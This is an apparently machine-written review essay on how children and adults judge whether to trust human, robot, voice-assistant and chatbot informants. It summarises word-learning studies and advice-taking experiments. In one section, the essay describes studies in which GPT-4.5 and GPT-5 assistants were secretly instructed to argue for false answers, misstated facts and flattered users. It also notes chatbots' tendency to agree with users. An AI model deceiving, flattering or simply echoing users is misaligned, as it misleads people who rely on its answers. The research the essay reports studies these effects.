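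Banerjee and Gangopadhyay asked children aged four to seven about the speakers' accuracy before the children learned new words from them. After the children had heard both speakers name familiar objects, the researchers asked whether one of them had given all the right names, and which one. All 24 children answered correctly. Both speakers then taught them names for new objects. When tested, the children picked the right object 61% of the time for the accurate speaker's words and 71% of the time for the inaccurate speaker's, a difference that could be due to chance, so asking had not made them learn selectively. However, the two speakers had given different names to the same object, so a child could remember both names without deciding which speaker to believe.

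Adults show a similar gap when they rate a chatbot as often wrong and follow its advice anyway.

### Avoiding someone without being able to say why

Toddlers are the most likely to show this gap, because they can act on a speaker's record before they can answer questions about it. In *Knowing How You Know*, toddlers re-evaluated a word they had learned after discovering that the person who taught it was unreliable. According to the paper, the most likely explanation is that children keep track of how reliable their sources are and reconsider what those sources have told them. This explanation assumes that the toddlers had properly learned the word beforehand.

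Krogh-Jespersen and Echols found a more limited kind of selectivity in 2012, when they tested 24-month-olds with one speaker each. The toddlers accepted a new name for an unfamiliar object regardless of the speaker's past accuracy, but they accepted a second name for a familiar object, such as a shoe, more readily from a speaker who had been accurate. Koenig and Woodward reported in 2010 that toddlers of the same age learned words equally well from accurate and inaccurate speakers at first, but two minutes later remembered the accurate speaker's words better.

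Toddlers therefore sometimes respond to accuracy without being asked about it. But nobody asked them afterwards who was better, so these experiments can't show that they were unable to say. Even the selective behaviour is uncertain at this age, because the two-year-olds tested by Schmid and colleagues showed no preference for the accurate speaker.

The evidence suggests that preschoolers don't have a feeling about the two women that they can't put into words. If they did, their choices should be better than their explicit judgments, but across Sobel and Finiasz's papers the judgments were better. In Corriveau and Harris's first experiment, the children who made mistakes on the explicit questions were also less selective. These averages can't rule out that a few children act on accuracy without being able to report it.

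### Doubting only when prompted

There is little sign that asking children about accuracy changes whom they believe when the errors are in naming things. Three- and four-year-olds favour an accurate woman without first being asked to judge her. Most of the five-year-olds in Schütte and colleagues' experiment did so without being asked beforehand to judge accuracy or to choose whom to ask for information. But most of this evidence comes from experiments in which one person is always right and the other always wrong. It is less clear whether a question would help children use a more mixed record, although it didn't help the three-year-olds in Pasquini and colleagues' study.

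Prompts may matter more when the reason to doubt a speaker is a motive to deceive. *Learning Who Knows What* cites research in which preschoolers were much better at rejecting deceptive claims when explicitly warned that the speaker might deceive them. It also cites evidence that preschoolers more easily identify the more accurate informant when somebody tells them about the informants than when they must judge from the informants' behaviour. But a warning is a stronger intervention than asking "Who was better?", because it gives children a fact they may not have known instead of only making them think about what they have already seen.

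*Why should I trust you?* (Stengelin, Grueneisen and Tomasello, 2018) tested whether children become suspicious without a warning. In the study, 47 five-year-olds and 48 seven-year-olds looked for a ball hidden in one of two boxes. In the cooperative version, the child and a partner each won a sticker if the child found the ball. In the competitive version, the partner won a sticker only if the child failed. The children played six practice rounds without hints and went on to the test only if they could say who would win what.

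A puppet then took over as the partner and watched the experimenter hide the ball behind a curtain. When the experimenter left the room, the puppet whispered a false hint to the child about which box held the ball. The rules had not mentioned hints, and nobody had asked the child whether the puppet was honest. The experimenter returned, sent the puppet out and let the child choose. In a second round, the puppet pointed to the other box, and the hint was again false. The table shows how many children went against each hint.

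| | First hint | Second hint |
|---|---|---|
| Age 5, cooperative | 0 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Age 5, competitive | 6 of 23 | 20 of 23 |
| Age 7, cooperative | 1 of 24 | 21 of 24 |
| Age 7, competitive | 11 of 24 | 22 of 24 |

Children of both ages were more suspicious of a competitor than of a partner who shared their interests, so some of them considered the puppet's motive without being prompted. But about three quarters of the five-year-olds and just over half of the seven-year-olds believed a competitor, even though they had correctly explained minutes earlier that he would benefit from their mistake.

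In an earlier experiment by Sher, Koenig and Rustichini, around half of the five-year-olds and almost all of the seven-year-olds were sceptical of an adult who gained if they chose wrongly. The adult's hint was an official part of that game, and the children knew it might be false. Stengelin and colleagues suggest that this alerted them to the risk of deception. The default view predicts this pattern, but the evidence again comes from comparing studies that differed in more than their rules.

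The second round tested the puppet's record instead of his motives. After one false hint, 76 of the 95 children went against the next one, compared with 18 who had gone against the first. Nobody asked them to judge the puppet between the two hints. A child who had followed the first hint, found nothing and switched boxes would have been following the second hint, so the children weren't just avoiding the empty box. The change was large even among children whose puppet had no reason to lie, so it didn't depend on suspecting him from the start.

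These children looked in the box and learned at once that the hint was false, an advantage people seldom have with an advisor. Even so, a child's choice doesn't always reveal what she thinks. One seven-year-old went against the first hint but followed the second, explaining that she thought the puppet would expect her to distrust it and so would tell the truth.

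## Can adults judge an AI advisor when nobody tells them it was wrong?

The children in the ball game could open the box, but a user who asks a chatbot about keeping hens may never learn whether its answer was right. Some researchers think this explains much of what looks like gullibility in adults. They think people would readily judge an advisor by its track record, but can't know that record without feedback on which answers were right.

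If people need feedback to judge an advisor, their reliance should follow its record when they learn the correct answers, but not when they don't. If they simply believe what they are told, feedback should change little, as it did for the nine three-year-olds who never found a sticker because they kept believing the adult.

### Learning who is good without being told

People can sometimes judge an advisor without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe a task from Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, in which people guessed the year of a historical event and then saw an advisor's best guess with a range around it. People could adapt to the advisor's quality even when nobody told them the right year. Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that people form an opinion of an advisor quickly and revise it unevenly, so an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than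 gain one.

Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested how people can judge an advisor without being told the right answer. If the question is when the US Constitution was signed (1787), an advisor who answers "between 1100 and 2020" or "1450" evidently doesn't know. A guess of 1778 is close enough to prompt whatever the listener half remembers, and she can check the advisor against that. Both checks depend on the answer being a number and on the listener knowing roughly where it should fall. A yes or no about hens has no such range, so it can't be absurdly far off.

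Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, also found learning on two-option questions. Their 46 participants glimpsed two boxes of dots and judged which held more. The researchers adjusted the difficulty throughout to keep everyone right about 71% of the time. After each judgment, one of four virtual advisors gave an opinion, and the participant could revise the answer and their confidence in it. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no such signal.

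Accurate advisors swayed both groups more than less accurate ones did, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the groups. Participants also gave more weight to advisors who said "I'm sure" only when they were right. Among the people without feedback, advisors' accuracy had a significant effect on decisions, but its effect on how people rated the advisors fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

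These participants had a lot of practice, meeting each advisor 100 times. They also rated every advisor on accuracy and other qualities after every second block of trials, so their use of the track record was not spontaneous.

### Agreement, weighted by confidence

Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. Someone who is 95% sure of an answer can be 95% sure that an advisor who agrees with it is right, and 95% sure that one who disagrees is wrong. If she is only 55% sure, she learns very little about the advisor from agreement or disagreement.

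Suppose two advisors each agree with a person on two questions out of four. The first agrees on the two where she is 95% sure and disagrees on the two where she is 55% sure, which gives an estimated accuracy of 70% (the average of 95%, 95%, 45% and 45%). The second agrees where she is 55% sure and disagrees where she is 95% sure, which gives 30% (the average of 55%, 55%, 5% and 5%). Someone who only counted agreements would rate the two advisors equally.

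In another experiment, Pescetelli and Yeung compared three advisors who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often. Without feedback, participants gave the most weight to the advisor who tended to agree when participants were sure. That advisor's lead was reliable over only one of the other two, so the support is modest. With feedback, the order partly reversed, and participants preferred advisors whose opinions repeated their own less. This is sensible, because an advisor who confirms what someone already knows adds little.

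Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin found something similar with machine-learning models in 2021. When people had no information about a model's performance, they relied on it more if it agreed with them on questions they felt confident about.

### Why agreement fails where the user knows least

Suppose a user is right on a share *q* of two-option questions, an advisor is right on a share *p*, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

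agreement = *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)

This expression equals (1 − *q*) + (2*q* − 1)*p*, so each extra point of advisor accuracy adds only 2*q* − 1 points of agreement.

| User's own accuracy | Agreement with an advisor who is right 90% of the time | Agreement with one who is right 50% of the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 60% | 58% | 50% | 8 points |
| 80% | 74% | 50% | 24 points |
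| 100% | 90% | 50% | 40 points |

A user who is guessing agrees with an excellent advisor as often as with a useless one. If she does worse than guessing, as people do on trick questions, she agrees less often with the better advisor. Even an expert would underestimate a good advisor if she assumed the advisor was right only as often as they agreed, unless she were never wrong herself.

When the signal is weak, a user needs much more experience to judge an advisor. For the gap in the table to be twice the standard error of the agreement rate, a user who is right 80% of the time needs about 17 answers, and one who is right 60% of the time needs about 156. No number of answers is enough for a user who is guessing. The user in the example can learn something this way about how well a chatbot handles commas, but on bylaws she has only whatever opinion carries over from other topics.

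Data from Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, fit the formula. Participants got to know two advisors, one right 80% of the time and the other about 60%, and then chose which to consult. On the dots task, where people were again right 71% of the time, they chose the better advisor in 57% of rounds without any feedback. On a second task, people judged whether events such as the first four-minute mile came before or after a given year, and were right only 59% of the time. Without feedback on this task, they chose the better advisor 45% of the time, no different from chance. Another group did the same task with feedback and chose the better advisor 67% of the time.

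The formula shows how little evidence people without feedback had about which advisor was better. In the dots task, the better advisor would agree with a participant in about 38 of 60 rounds, and the worse one in about 33. In the history task, the figures are 8.3 and 7.7 of 15 rounds. Someone who counted the agreements perfectly would find the better advisor ahead about 80% of the time in the dots task, but less than 60% of the time in the history task. The difference between the tasks therefore comes partly from the number of rounds, not only from how much people knew.

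### Advisors who share the user's mistakes

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, and agreement can be misleading when they aren't. In one of Jaquiery and Yeung's experiments, one advisor was right 80% of the time and agreed with the participant about 63% of the time. The other agreed 80% of the time, whether or not the participant was right, and so was correct only about 63% of the time. Judging them by agreement would rank the less accurate advisor higher. In the history version, people who got feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate advisor. Without feedback, some people in both versions strongly preferred the accurate advisor, and others strongly preferred the one who agreed more often.

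Pescetelli and Yeung found the same weakness when they varied advisors' accuracy and agreement separately. Without feedback, people rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, but rated accurate advisors no higher than inaccurate ones. Accuracy did affect their decisions, but less than agreement did. Even when people got feedback, an advisor who agreed with them more often influenced them more than an equally accurate one who agreed less.

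This matters for chatbots, which tend to go along with what users say. A chatbot that repeated the user's opinion would be right as often as she is, but would look perfect to her. Chatbots also learn from text people wrote, so they may share common misconceptions.

*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) tested how people used an AI's recommendations ("over 21" or "under 21") when they received no feedback. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the process behind the AI's advice.) On average, participants showed no learning during the experiment. How much they revised their judgments depended on their confidence and on whether the AI agreed with what they already thought.

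### Four wrong answers in a row

Jones and colleagues tested whether people need feedback to judge a chatbot that argues its case. Students first answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were in each answer. The researchers then picked four of each student's most confident answers, two right and two wrong, and had the student discuss those questions with an assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Hidden instructions specified which answer the model should argue for and allowed it to say false things.

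On the first four questions, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so twice, and an unhelpful one never did. The fifth question was one of those the student was least sure about, and the assistant always argued against the student's answer, so it was right for about half the students, whatever its record.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second experiment did not. At the end, all of them rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often the advisor had been wrong.

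| Assistant's record | Persuaded on the fifth question, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback | Rated error, with feedback | Rated error, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 95% | 90% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Mixed | 80% | 88% | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| Unhelpful | 61% | 89% | 5.6 | 4.0 |

With feedback, students relied on the helpful assistant more than on the unhelpful one. Reliance on the mixed assistant fell in between, though on this measure it didn't differ reliably from either. Without feedback, an assistant's record didn't affect how much students relied on it, and even four wrong answers in a row didn't reduce their reliance.

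In Jones and colleagues' study, students relied heavily on the assistant at first and relied on it less only when feedback exposed its mistakes. The researchers had expected students to start out wary and defer to the assistant once it had proved itself. The result fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's finding that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one.

The result also contradicts the idea that adults believe whatever a chatbot tells them, because four pieces of feedback cut the unhelpful assistant's success from 89% to 61%. But 61% is still high, so a lack of feedback can't be the only obstacle to judging an advisor.

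The design gave students less information than a user might have in real life. Every assistant agreed with the student on exactly two of the first four questions, so nobody could learn anything by counting agreements. Weighting them by confidence would have helped little, because students were about equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have prevented the kind of learning that Pescetelli and Yeung found. But these students could have learned very little from agreement anyway, because they got 49% of the 30 questions right, which is almost exactly the point at which the formula gives the same result for every advisor.

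### Rejecting the claim and keeping the advisor

The last column of the table shows that even without feedback, students rated the helpful assistant as being wrong less often than the other two. But they then relied on all three alike. Their ratings were also inaccurate, since they gave the same score to an assistant that was wrong half the time and one that was wrong every time.

The first four conversations may explain the ratings. When the assistant disagreed with them, students without feedback gave way to the helpful one 83% of the time and to the unhelpful one 53% of the time. The difference was already there in the first conversation, before any assistant had a track record, so growing trust in the helpful assistant is probably not the whole explanation. Across both experiments, participants gave way in 84% of first disagreements when the assistant argued for the truth and in 57% when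 it argued for a falsehood.

The advantage of being right depends on how confident the listener is in her own answer. Jones and colleagues pooled the 677 conversations in which the assistant's record could not have influenced the outcome. By their estimate, being right raised the assistant's chance of persuading someone by about 17 percentage points when she was 90% confident in her own answer, but by only about one point when she was 50% confident. Most of the difference came from people who were confident and right, and who refused to change their answers. People who were confident but wrong changed theirs almost as readily as people who were unsure.

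This analysis was exploratory, and the assistants occasionally gave up a false position, which contributed to the effect. Without those conversations, the overall advantage for the truth is not quite significant (p = 0.053), but the link with confidence remains.

Students often resisted a false claim they had reason to doubt, but thought no worse of the assistant on the next question. Three-year-olds did the same with the familiar teacher who misnamed objects. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

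That may have been more reasonable than it sounds. When students said they were at least 90% confident, they were wrong 45% of the time. A student who knew this about herself would treat a disagreement with the assistant as little better than a coin toss over who was right, and four disagreements would give her no basis for condemning it. Alternatively, students may have inferred how good the assistant was from how often they had gone along with it.

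### The randomized replication

The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in ways unrelated to feedback. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a third with 420 students, randomly assigning each a helpful or an unhelpful assistant, with or without feedback. They also changed the last question to the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer to it.

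Instead of a conversation, half the students saw a bare hint, a single line in which the assistant named an answer and gave no reason. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

| | Helpful record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Bare hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Bare hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

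The assistant's record again mattered when students had feedback and made no reliable difference when they didn't, even though this time they had good reason to trust their own answer.

Bare hints were much less persuasive than conversations, but students who received feedback still distinguished good hints from bad ones. On the study's main measure, a good record helped a hint about as much as it helped a conversation. Students may therefore have simply learned that the assistant's answers were worth following, without building rapport through conversation. A secondary measure, how far students' confidence shifted, gave weak evidence that the record mattered more in conversation (p = 0.049).

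Students with feedback were 27 points less likely to follow the unhelpful assistant and 29 points more likely to follow the helpful one, so they must have used what the feedback told them. If learning the correct answers had merely prompted them to doubt, by drawing their attention to accuracy, it should have reduced their reliance on both assistants.

Some of the feedback was about the students themselves. Every student who received it learned that two of the four answers she had been surest of were wrong, which is a good reason to rely on someone else. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* proposes separating the two kinds of feedback by giving some people feedback on the AI and others feedback on their own judgment. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, everyone with feedback learned the same thing about her own judgment, so the 46-point gap between the two assistants must come from the assistants'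 track records.

Two thirds of the students who had watched the assistant get four questions right gave up a correct answer on the fifth because of its advice. Suppose such a student thinks the assistant is right 85% of the time and is 95% sure of her own answer. If she trusts both figures and treats the two judgments as independent, the odds are about three to one that she is right, and she should keep her answer. But if answers she feels that sure of are right only 55% of the time, the odds are nearly five to one against her. Deferring to the assistant would then be a sensible policy for her, even though it led to a wrong answer on this question.

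### When the advisor is a person

The fourth experiment compared the assistant, now running GPT-5, with human advisors. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, paired some of them, and gave one person in each pair the same instructions to persuade that the model received. All 263 decision-makers got feedback, but nobody told them whether their advisor was a person or a machine. The advisor's record was either helpful or mixed.

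On the last question, the helpful AI persuaded 90% of people and the mixed AI 55%. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People had feedback in every case, so feedback alone doesn't guarantee that they will rely on an advisor according to its track record.

People's ideas about machines probably don't explain the whole difference. Of the people who talked to the AI, 94% recognized it as one. Those who talked to a human did no better than chance at telling which they had talked to, and 53% thought it was an AI. The ones who thought so gave way about as often as the ones who didn't.

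The human advisors may instead have got less credit for their good record because they explained their answers badly. Even when defending the right answer, they said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One defended a true claim by saying that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. People who had a helpful human advisor noticed that he was seldom wrong, yet rated him no more reliable than one whose advice was mixed. They seem to have judged him partly by his reasons, and a correct answer looks like luck when the reason given for it is silly. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so give more weight to a machine's past performance.

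Before it had any track record, the AI won 83% of first disagreements, compared with 50% for the humans. The helpful AI's success rate rose only to 90% over its five conversations, which was not a reliable increase. In a fairer comparison, which adjusts for the AI having argued for the truth more often at the start, the rate rose from 74% to 90%. That rise is probably real (p = 0.041), but it was not significant in other versions of the comparison.

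### How far the results reach

All the participants in the comparison between feedback and no feedback were undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21. The online adults in the fourth experiment also adjusted to the AI's record, but they all had feedback, so nobody knows how they would have done without it.

The students had only five short conversations in one sitting, far fewer than a regular user has with a chatbot. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants met each advisor 100 times and had four to compare. They were also asked to judge the advisors repeatedly, while the students rated theirs only at the end. Any of these differences could explain why only one group learned without feedback. The difference in how often they were asked is the most interesting, because it bears on whether people use an advisor's track record without prompting. An experiment that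 kept Jones and colleagues' conversations but asked half the students after each one how good the advisor was would help show whether being asked matters.

Students probably relied on the model more than they would in everyday use, because it was told to persuade them. When GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 had to defend a false answer, it made false statements in 94% of conversations and rarely gave up. An ordinary chatbot that is wrong by accident may back down when a user objects. OpenAI has since retired GPT-4.5, and a current model might argue even better. But the unhelpful assistant made its first four errors on questions where students felt confident. Real users mostly ask about things they don't know, so everyday errors should be harder to catch.

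The instruction to think critically could have made students warier than ordinary users, so it doesn't explain why they followed a consistently wrong assistant. Low motivation might explain it, because they earned nothing for being right. In the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, small payments restored only part of the accuracy people lost to bad AI advice. Payments might therefore have narrowed the gap in Jones and colleagues' study without closing it.

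The feedback in the study was also unusually good because it was immediate and indisputable. A friend's remark or a conflicting web page has less authority, and these experiments don't show how much such feedback a person needs before she thinks less of a chatbot.

### What people go by instead

People who can't see an advisor's record can still judge it by other cues, such as how fast it answers. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming had people watch humans or AI systems make decisions and say how confident each seemed. According to HotHardware's *The Confidence Trap*, people thought an agent was more confident when it answered quickly, even when that impression was unjustified. Pescetelli and Yeung found that advice worded "I'm sure" swayed people more than advice worded "I think". A fast reply may therefore make a chatbot more persuasive, even though its speed depends partly on how busy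 its servers are.

Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people were more confident in a language model's answer when its explanation was longer, though answers with longer explanations were no more accurate. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, the AI's messages were about four times as long as the human advisors'. Their length may have contributed to the AI's advantage, but the experiment can't show whether it did because the researchers did not vary length.

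An assistant that flattered the person in its opening message was also more likely to persuade her. Jones and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, because they did not assign flattery at random. The use of mathematics and general principles was a more useful sign, since the models used them more often when defending the truth, but arguments that used them were no more likely to succeed. Students who said they enjoyed thinking hard resisted somewhat better than the rest, but those who described themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability did not.

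Fluent advice can also raise readers' confidence without giving them anything to disagree with. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In one experiment, 200 people could choose to see a plan written by GPT-4, and in another the researchers randomly chose which of 300 people would see one. The researchers had removed an important step from every AI plan. They told participants that the AI could make mistakes, advised them to check important information, and offered $10 for the most complete plan.

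People who saw the AI's plan became more confident in the AI and in themselves, which shows that trust can grow with use when nobody has checked anything. Those who chose to see the plan or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but they often failed to notice what was missing. Omissions are especially hard to catch because a user who checks each sentence against what she knows may find them all true. Every AI plan had the same kind of flaw, so the experiments can't show whether people would have trusted a complete plan more.

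## Do children judge machines by their track record?

Children might watch a machine's mistakes more closely than a person's, because a woman who calls a spoon a duck may be joking, distracted or ignorant, while a robot that does it may be broken. Or they might pay little attention to a machine's mistakes because they have already decided what machines are good for. Researchers have tested both possibilities with computers, robots and voice assistants since 2013. Their work on children and generative AI is newer, and consists mostly of workshops and interviews that don't control how often the AI is right.

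### Accurate and inaccurate machines

In 2013, Judith Danovitch and Reem Alzahabi showed children aged three to five one computer that answered questions correctly and another that answered incorrectly. The children then preferred information from the accurate computer when answering questions about unfamiliar things. The computers only displayed pictures, so the preference can't have depended on a friendly voice.

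In *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots*, Brink and Wellman (2018) had 102 three-year-olds learn new names from either a pair of social robots or a pair of inanimate machines. The children trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one, especially if they thought the devices had something like a mind. The full study appeared in 2020, and Emma Young, writing about it for the British Psychological Society, concluded that accuracy alone isn't enough to earn the trust of children this young.

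The New Daily's *Who kids trust* (2023) describes two experiments in which Anna-Elisabeth Baumann and colleagues had children compare a machine with a person instead of with another machine. A robot named familiar objects correctly while a woman got them wrong, and then each gave a different name to an unfamiliar object. Five-year-olds tended to accept the robot's name, whether it was the humanoid Nao or Cozmo, which looks like a small truck. Three-year-olds had no clear preference. Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) found a similar age difference with informants who didn't speak, in *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*. Three-year-olds were sensitive to accuracy but hesitated to side with a competent robot against an incompetent human.

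In Baumann's experiments the robot was always the accurate one, so a five-year-old who simply liked robots would also have chosen it. Rebecca Stower, Arvid Kappas and Kristyn Sommer addressed this in 2024 by including a condition in which the robot and the human were both accurate. Children still preferred the robot, so accuracy can't fully explain their choices. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* cautions that the children watched videos online and that the robots may have appealed to them partly because they were new to them.

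In the first experiment of *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023), 90 Chinese children aged four to six chose between a smart speaker and a woman, with no track record for either. The children preferred to ask the speaker, more so at six than at four. The second experiment varied accuracy with 90 children aged three to five, and the preference for the speaker disappeared when it was wrong. Three-year-olds were the least sensitive to its mistakes. But the experimenter prompted the children to use accuracy by asking, before each gave a final answer, "Who do you think is right? Who do you trust?"

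### When the machine is the only informant

Children in these experiments also had two informants to compare. Preschoolers who hear from only one person often accept what she says even if she has been wrong before, but they seem less likely to do so with a machine.

Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant*, tested 120 children in Singapore aged three to five. Each child watched either a robot or an adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same informant name new ones. An earlier summary of the experiment, *Do children really have a trust bias?*, reported that the children rejected names from the inaccurate robot but not from the inaccurate human. The 2024 paper found this difference only among the younger children. Each of the four groups had about 30 children, so splitting them by age leaves small samples.

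*Living in a digital ecology* (2025) supports the finding in a study of 180 Chinese preschoolers aged three and four. The children trusted voice assistants and robots according to their past accuracy, but generally trusted even humans who had been wrong. Before the test, the researchers interviewed the children about the informants' agency, but not about their accuracy. The interview may have made the difference between people and machines more noticeable.

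The results suggest that children's default to trust is narrower than it seemed in studies with human informants. In the sticker game, three-year-olds learned to ignore a misleading arrow more readily than an adult's false claims. Young children may treat a talking robot more like the arrow than like the adult. They may also doubt a mistaken adult as much as a mistaken robot but be less willing to contradict the adult, because they have been taught to be polite to people and not to robots. If so, experiments with human informants underestimate how closely children track accuracy.

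*School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults* (Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed experiment on a lone machine. Over Zoom, 168 children aged four to seven played a word-guessing game with either the robot Nao or a woman called Anne. In each of eight rounds, the partner said which of three made-up names belonged to an unfamiliar object, and the child then chose a name. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four. After every round, the experimenter told the child who had been right.

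After each mistake, some partners said "oops I made a mistake", some also apologised, and others said "ha ha I told you the wrong one." Counting robot and human partners separately, there were six groups of 28 children. The table shows the range across the groups. A child who guessed would agree with the partner 33% of the time.

| Partner's record before the choice | Share of answers right so far | Children who followed the partner |
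|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61–62% |
| Four right, one wrong | 80% | 57–68% |
| Four right, two wrong | 67% | 25–43%, but 7% for the woman who misled on purpose |
| Four right, three wrong | 57% | 18–25%, but 11% for the woman who misled on purpose |

Most children followed an unfamiliar partner before seeing any track record, and it made no difference whether the partner was a robot. They followed it more after it had been right twice. Most still followed it after one mistake, but not after two.

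A child who went by the partner's overall record would have kept accepting its answers to the end. Even after three mistakes, the partner had been right 57% of the time, so by that record each of the other two names had only about a 21% chance of being right. The children instead gave more weight to the latest answers. That makes sense if they thought the robot had broken down or Anne had started playing tricks. A count of right and wrong answers is useful only while the advisor stays the same, and a user whose chatbot has just been updated faces a similar problem.

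The experimenters didn't ask the children how accurate their partner was until the game was over, so this study comes closer to testing spontaneous use of a track record than most experiments with machines. But an experimenter announced after each round whether "Nao" was correct, which drew attention to its accuracy. Flanagan and colleagues also ran the game with 168 adults. Older children were less trusting than either younger children or adults, and became even more sceptical after errors, so suspicion of machines evidently doesn't increase steadily with age.

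### A person, a tool or a kind of thing

Researchers have offered three explanations of how children think about machines that answer questions. A child might treat a robot like a person who knows some things and not others. She might treat it as a tool that either works or is broken. Or she might see machines as a category with its own strengths and weaknesses, such as being good at facts and bad at feelings. The table shows how each account most naturally predicts children will respond when a machine makes mistakes.

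| How the child sees the machine | After one error | After several errors in one subject |
|---|---|---|
| A person with knowledge | Keeps listening, unless the error looks deliberate | Doubts it on that subject, and perhaps somewhat on others |
| A tool | Thinks it is broken and stops using it, or dismisses the error as a glitch | Doubts it on every subject until somebody repairs it |
| A category with its own strengths | Changes her mind very little | Doubts machines in general on that subject, but still asks them about others |

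Flanagan and colleagues' data mostly support the person account. The children forgave a single error by the robot about as readily as one by the woman. After two errors, they were less likely to follow a partner who had misled them on purpose than one who had made a mistake. Six- and seven-year-olds also trusted an apologetic robot more than an apologetic woman, which would be odd if they saw the robot as a broken tool. Flanagan and colleagues suggest that older children expect people to apologise out of politeness, and so take a robot's apology as more sincere.

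But some of the children's explanations for the robot's mistakes were mechanical, such as "it's broken". And the preschoolers in Singapore and China were less forgiving of an inaccurate machine than of an inaccurate adult, which suggests that children don't always judge machines as they judge people.

Evidence is also mixed on whether a machine has to seem to have a mind for children to trust it. Brink and Wellman found that three-year-olds trusted a machine more if it seemed to have a mind, and *Living in a digital ecology* linked beliefs about agency to trust in voice assistants. Flanagan and colleagues found no such link among four- to seven-year-olds, but children who believed that the robot "knows the answers to a lot of questions" did trust it more. In *The Minds That Matter*, researchers described robots as having a mind, a heart or just a body, and children began to favour the one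 with a mind as a source of facts only at about seven and a half. The children had not seen any of the robots' answers checked, so they had to rely on the descriptions instead of a track record.

The tool account better explains what children say about voice assistants. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why kids don't trust Alexa*, Silvia Lovato found that children asked the assistants a lot about fantasy creatures. The assistants often answered "I don't know", which made them seem less trustworthy. A device meant to answer questions fails at its job when it gives that answer, whereas a person can get credit for admitting ignorance.

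### Machines that children prefer without a record

Much of the support for the category account comes from experiments in which children never learned whether the machine was right. In *Children's Trust in and Learning From Voice Assistants* (Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch, 2022), children compared an unfamiliar voice assistant with a human. *Is the Device Always Right?* (Girouard, 2021) reported that seven- and eight-year-olds trusted the assistant on science and culture. Four- and five-year-olds also trusted it for personal information about the researcher, which it had no obvious way of knowing. Children in Li and colleagues' study likewise favored a smart speaker more for naming objects than for explaining the customs of an invented people.

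The same pattern appears with search engines. In *Children's trust in Google's ability to answer questions*, Girouard-Hallam and Danovitch (2025) asked 164 children aged seven to ten to judge how well Google and a person could answer questions about past, present and future events. The children trusted Google more about the past and present than about the future, which they thought neither Google nor the person could answer questions about accurately.

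These children thought different machines were good at different subjects, so they had more than a single general impression of machines. But they based these distinctions on ideas about machines rather than on mistakes they had observed, and such ideas can be wrong. The language models that Chetvergov and colleagues tested nearly always did best on psychology and behaviour, so a child who assumed that a chatbot must be weakest on anything to do with people would have been wrong.

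Strong expectations may also make children less critical of what a machine tells them. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 310 children aged four to six a choice between the voice assistant they knew best and either another child or a teacher. An experimenter read out two answers to questions such as why lights turn on. One explained why ("the circuit is complete, and electricity flows"), and the other was circular ("because the switch is turned on, and it gives us light").

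Children preferred the assistant to the other child, with no sign that the quality of its explanations mattered. Most also preferred it to the teacher. Haber and colleagues suggest that children may treat assistants as tools, valuing their speed and convenience, and check what they say less critically than what a person says.

That conclusion goes somewhat further than the results. In the experiment with the teacher, children were more likely to favour the assistant's answers when its explanations were the good ones. When the teacher's were better, the children split evenly over who was better at answering science questions, so good explanations were enough to remove the assistant's advantage. The comparison also favoured the assistant, because it was a familiar device that the experimenter had introduced as able to answer questions, while the teacher was a stranger in a picture. The experimenter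 also asked whose answer the children liked, which is not quite the same as whose they believed.

### Chatbots and schoolwork

A thirteen-year-old can't spot errors in a chatbot's answer about the causes of a war as easily as a preschooler can tell that a ball has been called by the wrong name.

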